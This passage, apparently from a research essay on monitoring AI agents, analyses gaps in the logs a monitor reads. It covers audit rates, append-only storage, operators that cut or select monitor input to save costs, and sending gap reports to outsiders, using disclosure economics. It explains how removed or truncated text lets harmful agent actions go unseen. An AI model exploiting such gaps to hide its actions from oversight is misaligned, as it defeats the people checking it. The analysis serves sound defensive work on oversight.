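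Random audits give every case in that remainder some chance of review. If the company audits 5% of them and the auditors catch 80% of the harmful ones they read, it finds 4% of the hidden harm. Someone who gains G if undetected and loses L if caught comes out ahead on average unless L is at least 24 times G. An employee who could lose a job may be deterred, but an outsider whom nobody can identify probably won't be. The audit also comes too late to save a deleted backup. Its main value may be that it gives the developer an unbiased estimate of how often gaps hide harm and gives reviewers the feedback that Jin and colleagues' players needed.

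Storage that the agent can't alter reduces the number of cases that need a person. The software copies each event to a separate system as it happens, and the agent's account can add entries there but can't change or delete them. If a lookup in this storage restored the missing text in 90% of cases, only about 110 of the 1,101 cases would still need a person, and five reviewers could handle those. An adversary would also gain very little by removing text from the monitor's input. However, the storage can't supply a record of a phone call that nobody logged, and it doesn't protect against its administrators. It also keeps private material that the company might otherwise have deleted.

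Storage seems the best defense to start with, because it helps whether a gap was deliberate or accidental. The other three defenses determine what happens to the cases storage can't resolve. Even with all four, the company still needs a default for when the queue is full, and that default can reasonably differ by action. For example, the company might block unreviewed deletions of backups but allow unreviewed edits to a draft.

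### Gaps caused by the operator

The operator, the company that runs the agent and pays for its monitor, can also cause gaps, because a shorter input costs less to process. Suppose a monitor costs $1 per session to read everything and 20 cents to read an excerpt. At 100,000 sessions a day, using excerpts saves $80,000 a day. Suppose also that 100 of those sessions are harmful and that each one the monitor misses causes an average loss of $100,000. If using excerpts raises the miss rate from 10% to 50%, the monitor misses 40 more harmful sessions a day, which adds $4 million in losses. An operator that bore the whole loss would pay for the full reading, but if customers and other outsiders bear more than 98% of it, the operator saves money by using excerpts.

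If the operator shortens every record in the same way, the gaps are not evidence against the agent or the user, but anyone can use them to hide something.

The operator may also choose which parts the monitor reads. Milgrom analyzed a similar case, in which a salesman has more facts about a product than the buyer can take in. The salesman shows the most favorable ones, and the buyer assumes each hidden fact is no better than the worst one shown. An operator that wants to report few incidents has a similar incentive to choose settings that leave out the unfavorable parts of a record. This incentive would be weaker if the monitor chose what to read from the full log, or if software outside the operator's control selected passages at random.

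When a monitor reports that its input was cut, the report normally goes to the operator's own staff. Their employer saved money by making the cut, and they may be under pressure to decide that it didn't matter. The report should therefore also go to someone the operator doesn't control, such as the affected customer or a regulator. Under ISA 705, auditors similarly report management's restrictions on an audit to the people who oversee the company. An outside auditor could also receive the monitor's reports, but an auditor whom the operator pays and can replace is only partly independent.

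Sending records outside the company can expose personal messages, unpublished code and passwords. Someone could even cause a gap deliberately so that strangers read a colleague's session. To limit this exposure, the software can first send only counts, for example that the monitor read 101 of 400 events and the operator's length setting removed the other 299. From such counts, an outsider can learn how often the operator's settings cause gaps, and can then ask for the full text of a small random sample.

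The privacy cost also makes a refusal harder to interpret. In Smith's grade example, if revealing a grade costs a student the equivalent of 0.1 points, everyone below 2.2 stays silent, even though every student has a grade to show. An operator that refuses to hand over a transcript may likewise be protecting its customers. *Random Disclosure Costs* (Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu, 2026) treats this as the same problem as Dye's, because in both, outsiders don't know what disclosure would cost the silent party. For someone with no information, that cost is infinite. The paper also shows that if very bad outcomes are common enough, silence looks so damaging that people may disclose despite the cost. If an operator could show a redacted copy on its own premises, privacy would be a weaker excuse, so a refusal would be stronger evidence that it had something to hide.

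Outside review is also slow. An employee might decide a case in 20 minutes, while a customer or regulator could take a day. An agent can't wait that long for every deletion. For most actions, the operator's reviewer can decide at once and send the outsider a copy afterwards, which may discourage careless decisions but can't undo them. Waiting for the outsider makes sense only when the possible loss is large. Suppose a day's delay costs $500 and the outsider would catch any harm. If a case has a 1 in 2,000 chance of harm, waiting is worthwhile when the loss would exceed $1 million. If innocent gaps are rarer and the chance is 1 in 40, the threshold falls to $20,000.
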